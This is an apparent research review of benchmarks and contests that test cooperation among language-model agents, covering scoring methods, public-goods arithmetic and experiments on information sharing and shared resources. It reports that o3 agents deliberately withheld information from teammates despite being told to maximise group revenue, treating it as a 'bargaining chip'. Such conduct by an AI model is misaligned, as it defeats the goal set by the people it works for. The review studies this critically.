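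Smith and colleagues reported results for only one model because of computing costs. Far more capable models have since replaced it, so the average of 0.426 is a poor guide to how well current agents would do. Stronger models should make fewer errors of this kind, but the contest was not designed to test whether they would also be more willing to give up points for others.

The organisers also point out that the 14 scenarios cover a small fraction of the situations in which agents might have to cooperate, and that every scenario relies on text. People who work together also use gestures, images and tone of voice.

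### The MindGames Challenge of 2025

A year later, the NeurIPS programme included another contest for language model agents. NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* gives its aim as "testing and advancing the cooperative intelligence of LLM agents". Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, report that 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games:

- Colonel Blotto: two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever wins more battlefields wins the round.
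- Codenames: two teams of two compete. One member gives a one-word clue, and the other has to guess which words on the board it refers to.
- Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: three players talk before each round and then choose separately whether to cooperate with each opponent.
- Secret Mafia: a hidden minority among six players tries to eliminate the others, who vote on whom to expel.

Colonel Blotto is pure conflict, so it can't measure cooperation. Codenames requires close cooperation within a team whose members win or lose together. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the most similar to Concordia, but its scoring rule changed the incentives by giving +1 to the player or players with the highest total at the end and −1 to everyone else.

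With the payoffs of the earlier example (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), three players earn 6 each per round if they always cooperate and 2 each if they always defect. Either way, they tie for first place and each receives +1, so the extra points from cooperation don't improve their result. If one player defects in the last round of an otherwise cooperative game, that player finishes first and the other two receive −1.

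Cooperation can still help a player under this rule, but as an alliance against a third player. If two players cooperate with each other and defect against an opponent who always defects, each ally earns 4 per round and the opponent earns 2. A good result therefore shows that an agent can finish ahead of others, with or without an ally, but it is little evidence of whether the agent raised the group's total.

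One team, RLGaming, found that its agents learned to always defect in this game. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the agents had met too narrow a range of opponents in training. The scoring rule may also have contributed, since three agents that always defect still tie for first place.

Mistakes by other players distorted some of the rankings. In the final stage, 38.6% of Codenames games ended because a player gave an illegal clue, and half of the Secret Mafia games contained an error. Among agents using small models, the top-ranked Secret Mafia agent made errors in 4 of its 130 games, but other players made errors in 129 of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that its ranking mainly reflects its ability to survive while others failed. The Prisoner's Dilemma had no recorded errors because the software replaced every invalid move with cooperation, so an agent that failed to follow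 the format would have looked cooperative.

Unlike the Concordia entrants, the MindGames teams could choose and train their own models. One division allowed any model, and the other allowed only openly available models with fewer than 9 billion parameters. In2AI, whose three members had reached the Concordia final with MegaMind, won both divisions of the track that combined Colonel Blotto, Codenames and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It trained Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of Gemma 2 9B, with reinforcement learning and finished ahead of an entry that used GPT-5 without further training.

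In2AI designed its training around credit assignment. In Codenames, for example, it rewards a clue according to the guesses the clue leads to. If the partner's reply is unreadable, there are no guesses to judge, so In2AI leaves the clue out of training. An action also earns less credit if the team goes on to lose the game. Wang and colleagues think the gains came less from any one new component than from carefully designing the whole training system, including how it selected opponents.

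Few Concordia scaffolds clearly beat the baseline. Elaborate scaffolds may confuse a small model that has had no practice with them, and entrants had no way to give Gemma that practice. Other teams' experiments support this explanation but don't prove it, because they used different games and models. One team reported that its agent's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7% when it added a scaffold for memory and deduction. The win rate rose to 45% after the team trained the model on examples from a stronger model that used the same scaffold. A second team also found that extra memory made a small model play worse.

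Wang and colleagues have released a fixed set of leading agents from the contest so researchers can test new agents against the same opponents.

### The 2026 programme

In July 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced 16 competitions for that year's conference. None of their titles mentions cooperation or play between several agents. The closest in subject are competitions on steering models, predicting AI evaluation results, and AI agents for quantitative finance.

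## Does a high contest score show that an agent is cooperative?

Both contests ranked agents by their own returns, so a high score is a sign of cooperation only if cooperating with the chosen partners raised an agent's own return. Whether it does depends heavily on those partners, as a public-goods game illustrates. Four players each hold 10 points and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot gives every player 0.4 points, including those who contributed nothing. A player who contributes a point therefore loses 0.6 points overall, while the other three gain 1.2 in total.

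In the first test, the agent joins three players who contribute everything. If it free-rides, the pot holds 30 points and each player receives 12, so the agent ends with 22 and the others with 12 each. If it contributes everything too, all four end with 16. In the second test, copies of the agent fill all four seats. Each copy keeps its 10 points if they all free-ride and ends with 16 if they all contribute.

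Both policies average 16 over the two tests, so an agent that never gives anything ties with one that gives everything. If the organisers counted the first test twice, the free-rider would lead 18 to 16, and if they counted the second twice, the contributor would lead 16 to 14.

The contests were harder on contributors than this example, because even in resident mode at least one seat went to an outsider. Suppose copies of one policy hold m of the four seats. If all of them switch from free-riding to contributing, each copy's return changes by

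10(0.4m − 1),

because each copy gives up 10 points and gets 4 back from every copy's contribution. The change is −6 for one copy, −2 for two, +2 for three and +6 for four. It doesn't depend on how much the other players contribute, provided they don't react to what the copies do. With equal numbers of tests for one copy and for three, free-riders would finish 2 points ahead on average.

Partners who punish free-riding can break the tie. Suppose that in the first test each of the three contributors pays 1 point to take 3 points from a free-rider. The free-rider's return falls from 22 to 13, which lowers its average over the two tests to 11.5, while an agent that contributes still averages 16. Any fine would break the tie, and fines totaling more than 6 points make contributing the better choice even in the first test alone.

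A selfish agent can still score highest if it recognises what kind of partners it has. Suppose there are now three tests: one with contributors who never punish free-riders, one with contributors who do, and one with copies of the agent itself. An agent that free-rides only in the first test earns 22, 16 and 16, an average of 18. An agent that always contributes averages 16, and one that always free-rides averages 15.

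The Melting Pot contest mixed partners of these kinds. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, two of the six public scenarios in the Prisoner's Dilemma game had bots that always cooperated, one had bots that always defected, and three had bots that retaliated. Once provoked, the retaliating bots defected against everyone, so a cooperator could be punished for another player's defection. One team, rookie, thought that these bots encouraged defection.

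### Why the organisers scored own returns

Scoring an agent on its own return avoids comparing one player's welfare with another's. To add up the returns in a labour dispute, for example, you have to decide whether a point for the boss is worth as much as a point for a striking worker. Economists and philosophers have long found such comparisons problematic, and Smith and colleagues wanted to avoid them. Their ideal score avoids them by counting how many players cooperate, and the contest score by using only the points of the agent under test.

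Scoring agents on their own returns also penalises those that let others exploit them. Trivedi and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate "while remaining not too exploitable by antisocial others". In the public-goods game, an agent that contributes everything among three free-riders ends with 4 points, while each of them ends with 14. Scoring by the group's total would miss this exploitation, because the total rises from 40 to 46 when the agent contributes.

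Smith and colleagues also argue from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. They want cooperation that resists uncooperative strategies, stays stable where possible and changes only when a better form of cooperation is available. If people copy whatever earns the most, a strategy that earns 12 beside free-riders who earn 22 will not last long. On this view, an agent's cooperation can survive only if the agent protects its own return.

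These arguments are good reasons to measure an agent's own return, but whether that return measures cooperation depends on the scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues define an agent's cooperative intelligence as its average return over a chosen distribution of scenarios, so the definition includes how much each scenario counts. They restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. A test with three players who always contribute meets that condition, because a fourth contributor earns 16 and helps everyone else, but a free-rider scores higher, earning 22.

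Under Smith and colleagues' stricter condition for Concordia, an agent should do well only if it takes opportunities for mutual gain. They say that defecting "typically" lowered both the agent's own return and social welfare, but also that the test scenarios contained several opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

The number of scenarios in each game also affected how much each scenario counted. AIcrowd's published rules for the Melting Pot contest averaged scores within each game, then across the four games. In the public set, Clean Up had nine scenarios and Allelopathic Harvest had three, so each Allelopathic Harvest scenario counted three times as much as a Clean Up scenario, regardless of how well either tested cooperation.

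The link between the Concordia agents' returns and a language model's ratings of their behaviour supports the organisers' choice. But the model rated the agents from records of the episodes, so an agent's success may have improved the ratings it received.

### What the high-scoring Melting Pot entries were good at

Leibo and colleagues, who introduced Melting Pot, thought that an agent would need some grasp of social ideas such as trust, forgiveness and deception to solve its problems. But the winning entry of 2023 followed fixed rules, so a high score may not require that understanding. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Beyond the high score* by comparing entries' results in scenarios that did and didn't call for particular prosocial abilities.

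The contest organisers had labelled each of the 51 held-out scenarios for the presence or absence of 16 demands. Tešić and colleagues removed three labels that duplicated others and six that weren't associated with lower scores. Seven remained: reciprocity, forgiveness, convention following, teaching, time pressure, prosocial newcomers and playing as a visitor.

For each entry, they estimated an ability θ for each demand and a "base chance" ρ, all between 0 and 1. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors,

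λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇,

where λⱼ is θⱼ if demand j is present and ρ if it is absent. One of Team 1's entries, for example, had a base chance of 0.84, an ability of 0.42 for reciprocity and one of 0.97 for playing as a visitor. With none of the seven demands present, its expected score is 0.84 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scenario demands only reciprocity, the expected score falls to 0.14. If the only demand is to play as a visitor, it rises to 0.33.

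Higher-scoring entries had significantly higher base chances, so they tended to do better when none of the seven demands was present, but their prosocial abilities were not consistently higher. Some lower-scoring entries had much higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following than some leaders, and entries hardly differed in teaching, forgiveness or handling time pressure. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward prosocial ability.

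This result comes partly from the method. Tešić and colleagues examined how each label related to scores among the higher-scoring entries and kept the labels that went with lower scores, so these entries were bound to look better, on average, where those labels were absent. A scenario with none of the seven demands may still have required cooperation, since it could have had one of the six discarded labels.

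The base chance, ρ, is also closer to a measure of general skill than its name suggests. Every absent demand adds a factor of ρ, so ρ affects the expected score in nearly every scenario, including those that demand reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that ρ may reflect general competence. They also left the four games out of their model, so an entry that played the Prisoner's Dilemma game badly for some unrelated reason could appear to lack reciprocity. The study is good evidence that the contest score didn't track the labelled abilities, but weaker evidence that the top-scoring entries were uncooperative.

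The partners' returns are a more direct check of whether an agent is cooperative. The contest's appendix compares the focal and background players' returns for the top 12 teams in each game, and the organisers cite this comparison as a reason to use other measures besides the focal players' average. As described earlier, high-scoring teams often left the background players with low returns.

At least one team, Rookie, wanted its agents to cooperate with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma game but to cooperate only weakly with background players, or even defect against them. Each agent became a cooperator or a defector at the start of the episode. Because its agents couldn't reliably recognise one another, the team stopped its defectors from starting interactions, which kept them from harming their teammates.

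Low returns for background players don't prove that the focal agents harmed them. In the public-goods game, a bot that contributes everything among three free-riders earns only 4 points, because the other 12 of the 16 it could have earned depend on the other players. But a bot that plays badly might earn little no matter who joins it. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know what the same bots earn with different focal agents.

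### One Concordia contest, several rankings

An agent's rank in Concordia depended on whom it played and how the organisers combined its results. The official ranking used Elo ratings, but Smith and colleagues also tried several other methods. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats in one-to-one comparisons. Ranked Pairs accepts these results from strongest to weakest, leaving out any that would create a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. An experimental method compares individual runs without averaging them first.

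The table gives positions among the 25 entries and the organisers' rational agent, and then Elo positions in the six-agent final. Tied agents appear in the order Smith and colleagues list them.

| Agent | Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Individual runs | Final six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Avinaash Anand K's agent | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SSCT's super_agent | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
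| Taehun Cha's agent | 4 | 2 | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| Hyeonggeun Yun's agent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 5 |
| FairAltruisticV2 | 21 | 23 | 23 | 21 | not in final |

Cha's agent, the eventual winner, ranked from second to 13th in the evaluation phase, depending on the ranking method. The leading Elo ratings were too close to separate the agents clearly. MegaMind had 1588 and Cha's agent 1564, and on the usual Elo scale a 24-point lead means the higher-rated agent should win about 53% of comparisons. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo rankings can be unstable when differences are small.

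The final changed the order much more. MegaMind fell to sixth and last place with a rating of 1433, below the rational agent's 1459, while Cha's agent came first with 1561. Copeland's method, Ranked Pairs and a third voting rule all placed MegaMind fourth. But every method put the same three agents on top in the same order, so the choice of method can't explain Cha's victory. Cha's agent probably won partly because the finalists played one another instead of the organisers' characters, though chance may also have contributed.

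The published rankings also contain inconsistencies. Smith and colleagues write that the winner never ranked among the top five during the evaluation, but in their tables it ranks fourth by Elo and second by Copeland. MegaMind's Copeland score of 25 means that it beat all 25 rivals one to one, so it should rank first alone under Ranked Pairs, but it ties with super_agent. Either the Copeland and Ranked Pairs tables use different comparisons or one of them contains an error, so the winner's eighth place under Ranked Pairs is uncertain.

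The low rank of FairAltruisticV2 doesn't show that altruism hurt an agent's chances. It had an Elo rating of 1445, compared with 1477 for the rational agent. Its name is the only sign that it was altruistic, because the published descriptions of entries include none under that name, and some teams disguised their agents' names to make their designs harder to copy. Even if the agent was altruistic, it could have ranked low because it gave too much away, misunderstood the stories or had a poor scaffold.

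The Cooperative AI Foundation had hoped the contest would help establish a consensus on how to measure cooperation. Some entrants told the organisers afterwards that measures such as Elo didn't always match their intuitive idea of cooperation. None of the ranking methods could have fixed this, because they were all calculated from the agents' own returns.

### Scores that count teammates

Other scores would rank the same behaviour differently. The table applies four of them to the public-goods game without fines. One agent takes the fourth seat, and the last column compares each teammate's return with what that teammate would have received if a free-rider had taken the seat instead.

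| Three teammates | Agent | Own return | Each teammate's return | Social welfare | Change for each teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute everything | Free-rides | 22 | 12 | 58 | 0 |
| Contribute everything | Contributes half | 19 | 14 | 61 | +2 |
| Contribute everything | Contributes everything | 16 | 16 | 64 | +4 |
| Free-ride | Free-rides | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Free-ride | Contributes everything | 4 | 14 | 46 | +4 |

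Social welfare is the measure closest to the goal in the organisers' definition of cooperative intelligence, and it ranks contributors above free-riders with either set of partners. But it requires comparing players' welfare, which Smith and colleagues wanted to avoid, and, like team reward, it ignores who gets the points. Social welfare rises by 5 whether an agent takes 5 points from its teammates to gain 10 for itself or gives them 5 at no cost to itself.

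Teammates' return measures how well an agent's teammates did, but not whether the agent was responsible. Each teammate ends up with 14 points whether the agent contributes half its points among generous teammates or all of them among free-riders. The generous teammates produce most of their 14 points themselves, while the free-riders keep their original 10 and receive 4 from the agent.

The change in teammates' return separates these cases. The tester runs the scenario with the agent, then puts a reference agent in the same seat and keeps everything else the same:

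Δ = R(agent) − R(reference),

where R is the teammates' average return. This is the idea behind difference rewards, applied to a whole policy instead of a single action. If the partners react to the agent, Δ includes the effects of their reactions, so an agent that persuades others to contribute gets credit for it.

If every entrant faces the same partners, subtracting the reference doesn't change the ranking, because it takes the same amount off everyone's score. But a score of zero then means the teammates did as well as they would have with the reference agent. With a free-rider as the reference, a positive Δ means the teammates did better than they would have with a free-rider. With a full contributor as the reference, the free-rider scores −4 and the contributor 0. The reference also makes scores easier to compare when agents face different partners, as they do when entrants play one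 another.

One swap can be misleading if players' contributions depend on each other. In Clean Up, for example, an extra cleaner may add a lot when nobody else cleans and almost nothing when three others already do. Tešić and colleagues discuss the Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory that averages what a player adds to every possible group of teammates. It measures the player's contribution more fully, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of players. Sixteen players, as in Allelopathic Harvest, can form 65,536 groups, counting the empty one, so researchers usually have to approximate the value.

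If a score counts only teammates' returns, an agent can also raise it by sacrificing any amount of its own return. The wasteful gift described earlier would raise Δ even though it lowers the pair's total. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the agent's own return alongside Δ. In the public-goods game, an agent that contributes only when its teammates do earns 16 with a Δ of +4 among contributors, and 10 with a Δ of 0 among free-riders. An unconditional contributor has the same results among contributors, but among free-riders it earns only 4, with a Δ of +4. A free-rider has a Δ of 0 in both cases. The tester can distinguish all three agents by these two numbers if each agent is tested with both kinds of partner.

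These measurements need not add much work to a contest. The Concordia organisers already ran their rational agent in the same scenarios as the entries, so they could use it as the reference if they also recorded the other players' rewards.

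## Do language models help teammates when helping is free?

An agent that leaves its partners with low returns in a contest may be protecting its own score. Yadav and colleagues removed that motive with an experiment in which an agent loses nothing by helping and is told to maximise the group's revenue. The earlier threshold for helping, c/(b + c), is zero when the cost c is zero, so an agent that gives its teammates' reward any weight should help.

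### One hundred pieces of information

Ten agents, all running on the same language model, work for a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as one quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. If agents start with ten pieces each, they hold an average of 0.4 pieces out of the four a task needs, so they must get nearly all of them from teammates.

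On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces it holds and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits, and a new task replaces the submitted one. Agents can also send false values. A false value halves the recipient's revenue from the task that uses it, while the sender loses no money.

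The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever teammates request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Each task then takes two rounds, because an agent asks in one round and submits in the next, once its teammates have replied. Ten agents working on two tasks at a time can therefore complete about 10 × 2 × (20/2) = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, because copies of the pieces spread and agents later already held some of those they needed.

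Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each and compared their output with this ceiling of 204. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of it, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65% and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%. OpenAI's o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, reached only 17%.

### Separating unwillingness from incompetence

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to tell unwilling agents from incompetent ones. When software sends all the requests, the agents still decide whether to answer them. A willing team should then come close to the ceiling, so a low score suggests withholding. When software answers every request truthfully, the agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggests incompetence. The table gives each team's output as a percentage of the ceiling.

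| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

When replies were automated, o3 came close to the ceiling, so it could do the work, but it reached only 15% when requests were automated and it had to answer them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered teammates well but was poor at asking for what it needed.

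Moderate withholding can do a lot of damage. When software sent the requests, o3 answered 62% of them. At that rate, a task that needs four replies would get all four at the first attempt only about 15% of the time (0.62⁴).

The test for unwillingness has a flaw, however. With automatic requests, o3-mini's output fell by about two thirds and GPT-5-mini's by half, which should not happen if automation only relieves the agents of a chore. GPT-5-mini's output fell even though it answered a larger share of requests (65%, up from 45%). Both models also began to neglect their own tasks. For example, o3-mini submitted 61% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, down from 95%. The automatic requests may have distracted the agents or made their prompts harder to follow, so their low scores probably reflect more than unwillingness.

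The evidence against o3 is stronger, but o3 also failed to submit many tasks it could have finished. With requests automated, it completed 31 tasks, or 43% of the roughly 73 for which it had the necessary information. If it had submitted them all, it would have reached about 36% of the ceiling, so missing information still accounts for most of the shortfall.

### What the agents wrote

The agents also had to write their "private thoughts" each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Words about trade and bargaining appeared 27 times per 1,000 words in o3's notes and about once per 1,000 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

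This supports the view that o3 often withheld information on purpose. It doesn't support the same view of o3-mini, which had almost no such phrases (0.1%), and the figure for GPT-5-mini was only 8.1%. Yadav and colleagues still conclude that all three models failed deliberately. The o3-mini notes also seem to come from different runs, which averaged 27 completed tasks instead of the 103 in the main experiment.

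The search method was crude because it counted every use of the word "leverage", so a plan to leverage the public directory would count as bargaining. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model may write a note to justify something it would have done anyway. The response format they gave the agents put the list of actions before the note, so an agent that followed the format wrote its explanation after choosing. A note could still affect later rounds, because agents saw their old notes again.

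Some agents may also have thought that sending a piece of information meant giving it up. The published prompt mentions that agents can take unlimited actions, but not that the sender keeps a copy, and it describes sending as a way to "transfer" information. In one note, o3 proposed waiting for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which would be sensible if senders lost what they sent. An attentive agent could have learned from the directory that senders keep a copy, but a sentence in the prompt would have ruled out this explanation.

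The prompt also listed every agent's revenue in dollars, which may have encouraged agents to treat one another as competitors. A selfish agent may also get its own pieces sooner by offering a trade to teammates who are slow to reply, even though withholding a piece doesn't directly raise its revenue.

### A protocol, a bonus and a hidden scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a protocol that told agents the best policy, which was to ask for everything they needed, send what others requested and submit at once. The second was a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece an agent sent. The third hid other agents' revenues, system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows the average number of tasks completed.

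| Model | No remedy | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The bonus raised o3's output by 191%, to just under half of the ceiling. The number of tasks o3 could finish rose from about 77 to 129, and the share of those it submitted rose from 45% to 77%. The higher submission rate contributed about as much to the gain as better access to information, even though o3 received the bonus only for sending information.

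The protocol raised GPT-5-mini's output by 99%, more than the bonus did. Yadav and colleagues see the protocol as a remedy for incompetence and the bonus as one for unwillingness, but they had classified GPT-5-mini as unwilling in the automation test. The protocol also includes an instruction to send what others request, so it may work on both problems. In practice, agents that respond poorly to a general goal such as "maximise the group's revenue" may do much better with specific instructions.

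Even a selfish agent will send when it earns a bonus for sending. The response to the bonus therefore shows that o3 was able to share more, but not that it had become more willing to act on the group's goal.

Most models did better when revenues were hidden, but three things changed at once, so hiding revenues may not have been the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 132 to 112, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop could be chance.

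### Eight models in teams of copies

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models, too few to establish whether cooperation declines as models improve. o3 cooperated less than o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all eight models, the correlation between output and a general chatbot rating was 0.16, which is not significant (p = 0.71). A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction, or with none.

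Output is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, because it depends on competence too. Gemini 2.5 Flash was sixth in the main experiment, but it did better than five of the other seven models when requests were automated.

Every team consisted of ten copies of one model, so a single flaw in its behavior could stall the whole team. If each agent waits for the others to send first, nobody gets anything. The same agent might send readily and do well with teammates who send without waiting. Models may also treat their own copies differently from other agents. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, treats a partner differently depending on how similar the partner is said to be.

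Yadav and colleagues varied the number of rounds and found broadly the same ranking. o3 reached about 25% of the ceiling over 30 rounds, compared with 15% over 10. DeepSeek-R1's results were less stable, at about 76% over 10 rounds, 41% over 20 and 68% over 30. Five runs were evidently too few to estimate its performance reliably.

They also report that agents became much less efficient in teams of twenty, with o3-mini's efficiency falling from 95% to 47%. This comparison seems to mix two measures. For teams of ten, efficiency is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted. For teams of twenty, each published figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, which is roughly the maximum for a team of that size. As a share of the maximum, o3-mini's completed tasks fell only from 50% to 47%, and o3's rose slightly, from 17% to 18%. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 65% to 51%,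 and DeepSeek-R1's fell by about half.

### Free help with newer models

Newer models have since replaced all eight, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The closest test is in Malenfant's *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), where agents had to choose between doing their own task and searching for information that would keep a partner from making a dangerous choice.

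The agent earns 0.35 points by doing its own task. If it searches instead, it loses a fee but ensures that the team succeeds, and it receives a share of a 1-point reward. With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 45%, searching also earns the agent 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 points. Helping then leaves the agent's earnings unchanged, as in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues.

When helping earned the agent as much as its own task, Claude Opus 4.8 helped in all 405 decisions and GPT-5.6 Sol in 69% of them. Nemotron-3 Ultra, an openly available model, helped in only 11. Nemotron identified the higher-scoring option in 99.7% of separate questions about the payoffs, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the difference. When helping earned 0.05 points more than the agent's own task, Nemotron helped in 404 of 405 decisions. A small incentive was enough, much as the sharing bonus had been for some of the older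 models.

Malenfant told agents to maximise a private payoff, whereas Yadav and colleagues told them to maximise the group's revenue, so Nemotron broke no instruction when it didn't help its partner. Malenfant's result shows that models still differed greatly in 2026 when helping was free, but it doesn't show how they would respond if asked to put the group first. In a less artificial setting, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that four models often helped a peer without being told to and without sharing a reward.

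### When the team has one score

Other benchmarks give the whole team a single score, so they mainly test whether agents can exchange information, interpret it and act on it together.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents copies of the same maze, each with a different half of the squares hidden. The agents had to talk and agree on every move. Like *CooperBench*, it compared the pair with a single agent, which received both incomplete maps.

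Almost all of the 32 models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer to it, pairs of o3 agents averaged 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1-mini agents 0.39. Some failures came from basic misunderstandings. In one conversation, an agent described squares by row and then column, while its partner put the column first. The agents didn't notice the mismatch because the start and the goal were both on the diagonal, where the coordinates are the same in either order.

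The agent that spoke first had a large influence. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 started and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 starts, it usually describes its whole map and explains its coordinates, but when it goes second, it may copy its partner's vaguer style and plan only one step ahead. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weaker agents, even though o3 could see only half the maze.

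The card game Hanabi tests communication through hints. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five. The best models, which all reason at length before answering, averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23, and the best specialised programs score even higher in self-play.

Much of the difficulty was keeping track of the game. In one version, software listed what each player could deduce about every card. In another, the agents had to work this out themselves and keep notes from turn to turn. Without the software's help, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower, while o3 scored only 1.2 lower. With very brief instructions, o3 was also the best model in teams of two, three and four.

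o3 was among the best teammates in both the maze and Hanabi, but the second worst of eight in Yadav and colleagues' task, where each agent had its own revenue. This is possibly because a single team score leaves nothing to bargain over. The tasks also differ in other ways. The maze had two players and Hanabi at most five, while each of Yadav and colleagues' agents had nine teammates and many requests to answer. Still, the contrast shows that a high score on a shared-interest benchmark is a poor guide to whether a model will share information when its own score doesn't depend on sharing.

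Language models may also cope better with unfamiliar partners than earlier Hanabi agents, whose scores collapsed when they played with partners from other training runs. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok 3 Mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. Teams made up of only one of the models averaged 14.9 and 11.3, and the mixed teams scored between those averages. This is probably because language models have read about the same game and rely less on private conventions, but the result comes from only one pair of models.

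*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents handle longer sequences of requests. Two agents work in separate kitchens and pass things across a shared counter, but only one knows the recipe. If that agent needs a chopped apple and the chopping board is in the other kitchen, it has to ask its partner for each step. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 94% of the simplest tasks but only 4% of those that needed the most joint steps. Ten human volunteers were nearly perfect at every level.

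Most of the larger models were better at carrying out requests than at making them. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same weakness in the zero-cost experiment, where its output nearly tripled once software made the requests. Agents also did worse on the later steps of a recipe, even when each step was explicit. When Sun and colleagues moved a late step to the beginning, the agents did it much better, which suggests that they had lost track of their progress rather than that the step itself was difficult.

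Larger teams and longer tasks remain difficult for more recent models. The coding agents in *CooperBench* succeeded less often with each added agent. Agents that communicated more made fewer conflicting edits but didn't succeed more often. In *AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long collaborative tasks, success rates ranged from 20% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. All four models succeeded in at least half of the survival tasks, but none succeeded in more than half of the tasks that required close coordination. Even with Gemini 3 Flash, fewer than a third of the agents' actions contributed to the team's success.

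## Do language models cooperate when it costs them something?

In the experiment with 100 pieces of information, an agent that helped a teammate lost nothing. Other researchers have tested models in games where agents must give something up to cooperate, such as fish they leave in a lake or tokens they put into a common pot. The results seem to conflict. GPT-4o, for instance, had the best record in one of these games and the highest earnings in another, but in a third its agents became less cooperative over time.

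### A lake that refills

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for up to twelve months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock never recovers. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for pasture and clean river water.

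The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, because the other 50 double to 100. An agent that takes its 10-ton share every month ends the year with 120 tons. If all five take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each ends with 20.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10. The lake then starts the next month at 80 tons instead of 100. If all five cut their catch to 6 tons for a month, the lake recovers, and the greedy agent is 6 tons ahead while each of the others is 4 behind. But if the group holds the lake at 80, everyone gets 8 tons a month from then on. The greedy agent then loses 22 tons over the remaining eleven months, more than the extra 10 it took. Even a selfish agent therefore has a good reason to hold back, unless it expects the others to help the lake recover.

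Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, each time with a group of copies of that model. Most models exhausted the resource within the first two months. GPT-4o made it last the full year in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. The GPT-4o agents averaged 66 units each, out of a possible 120.

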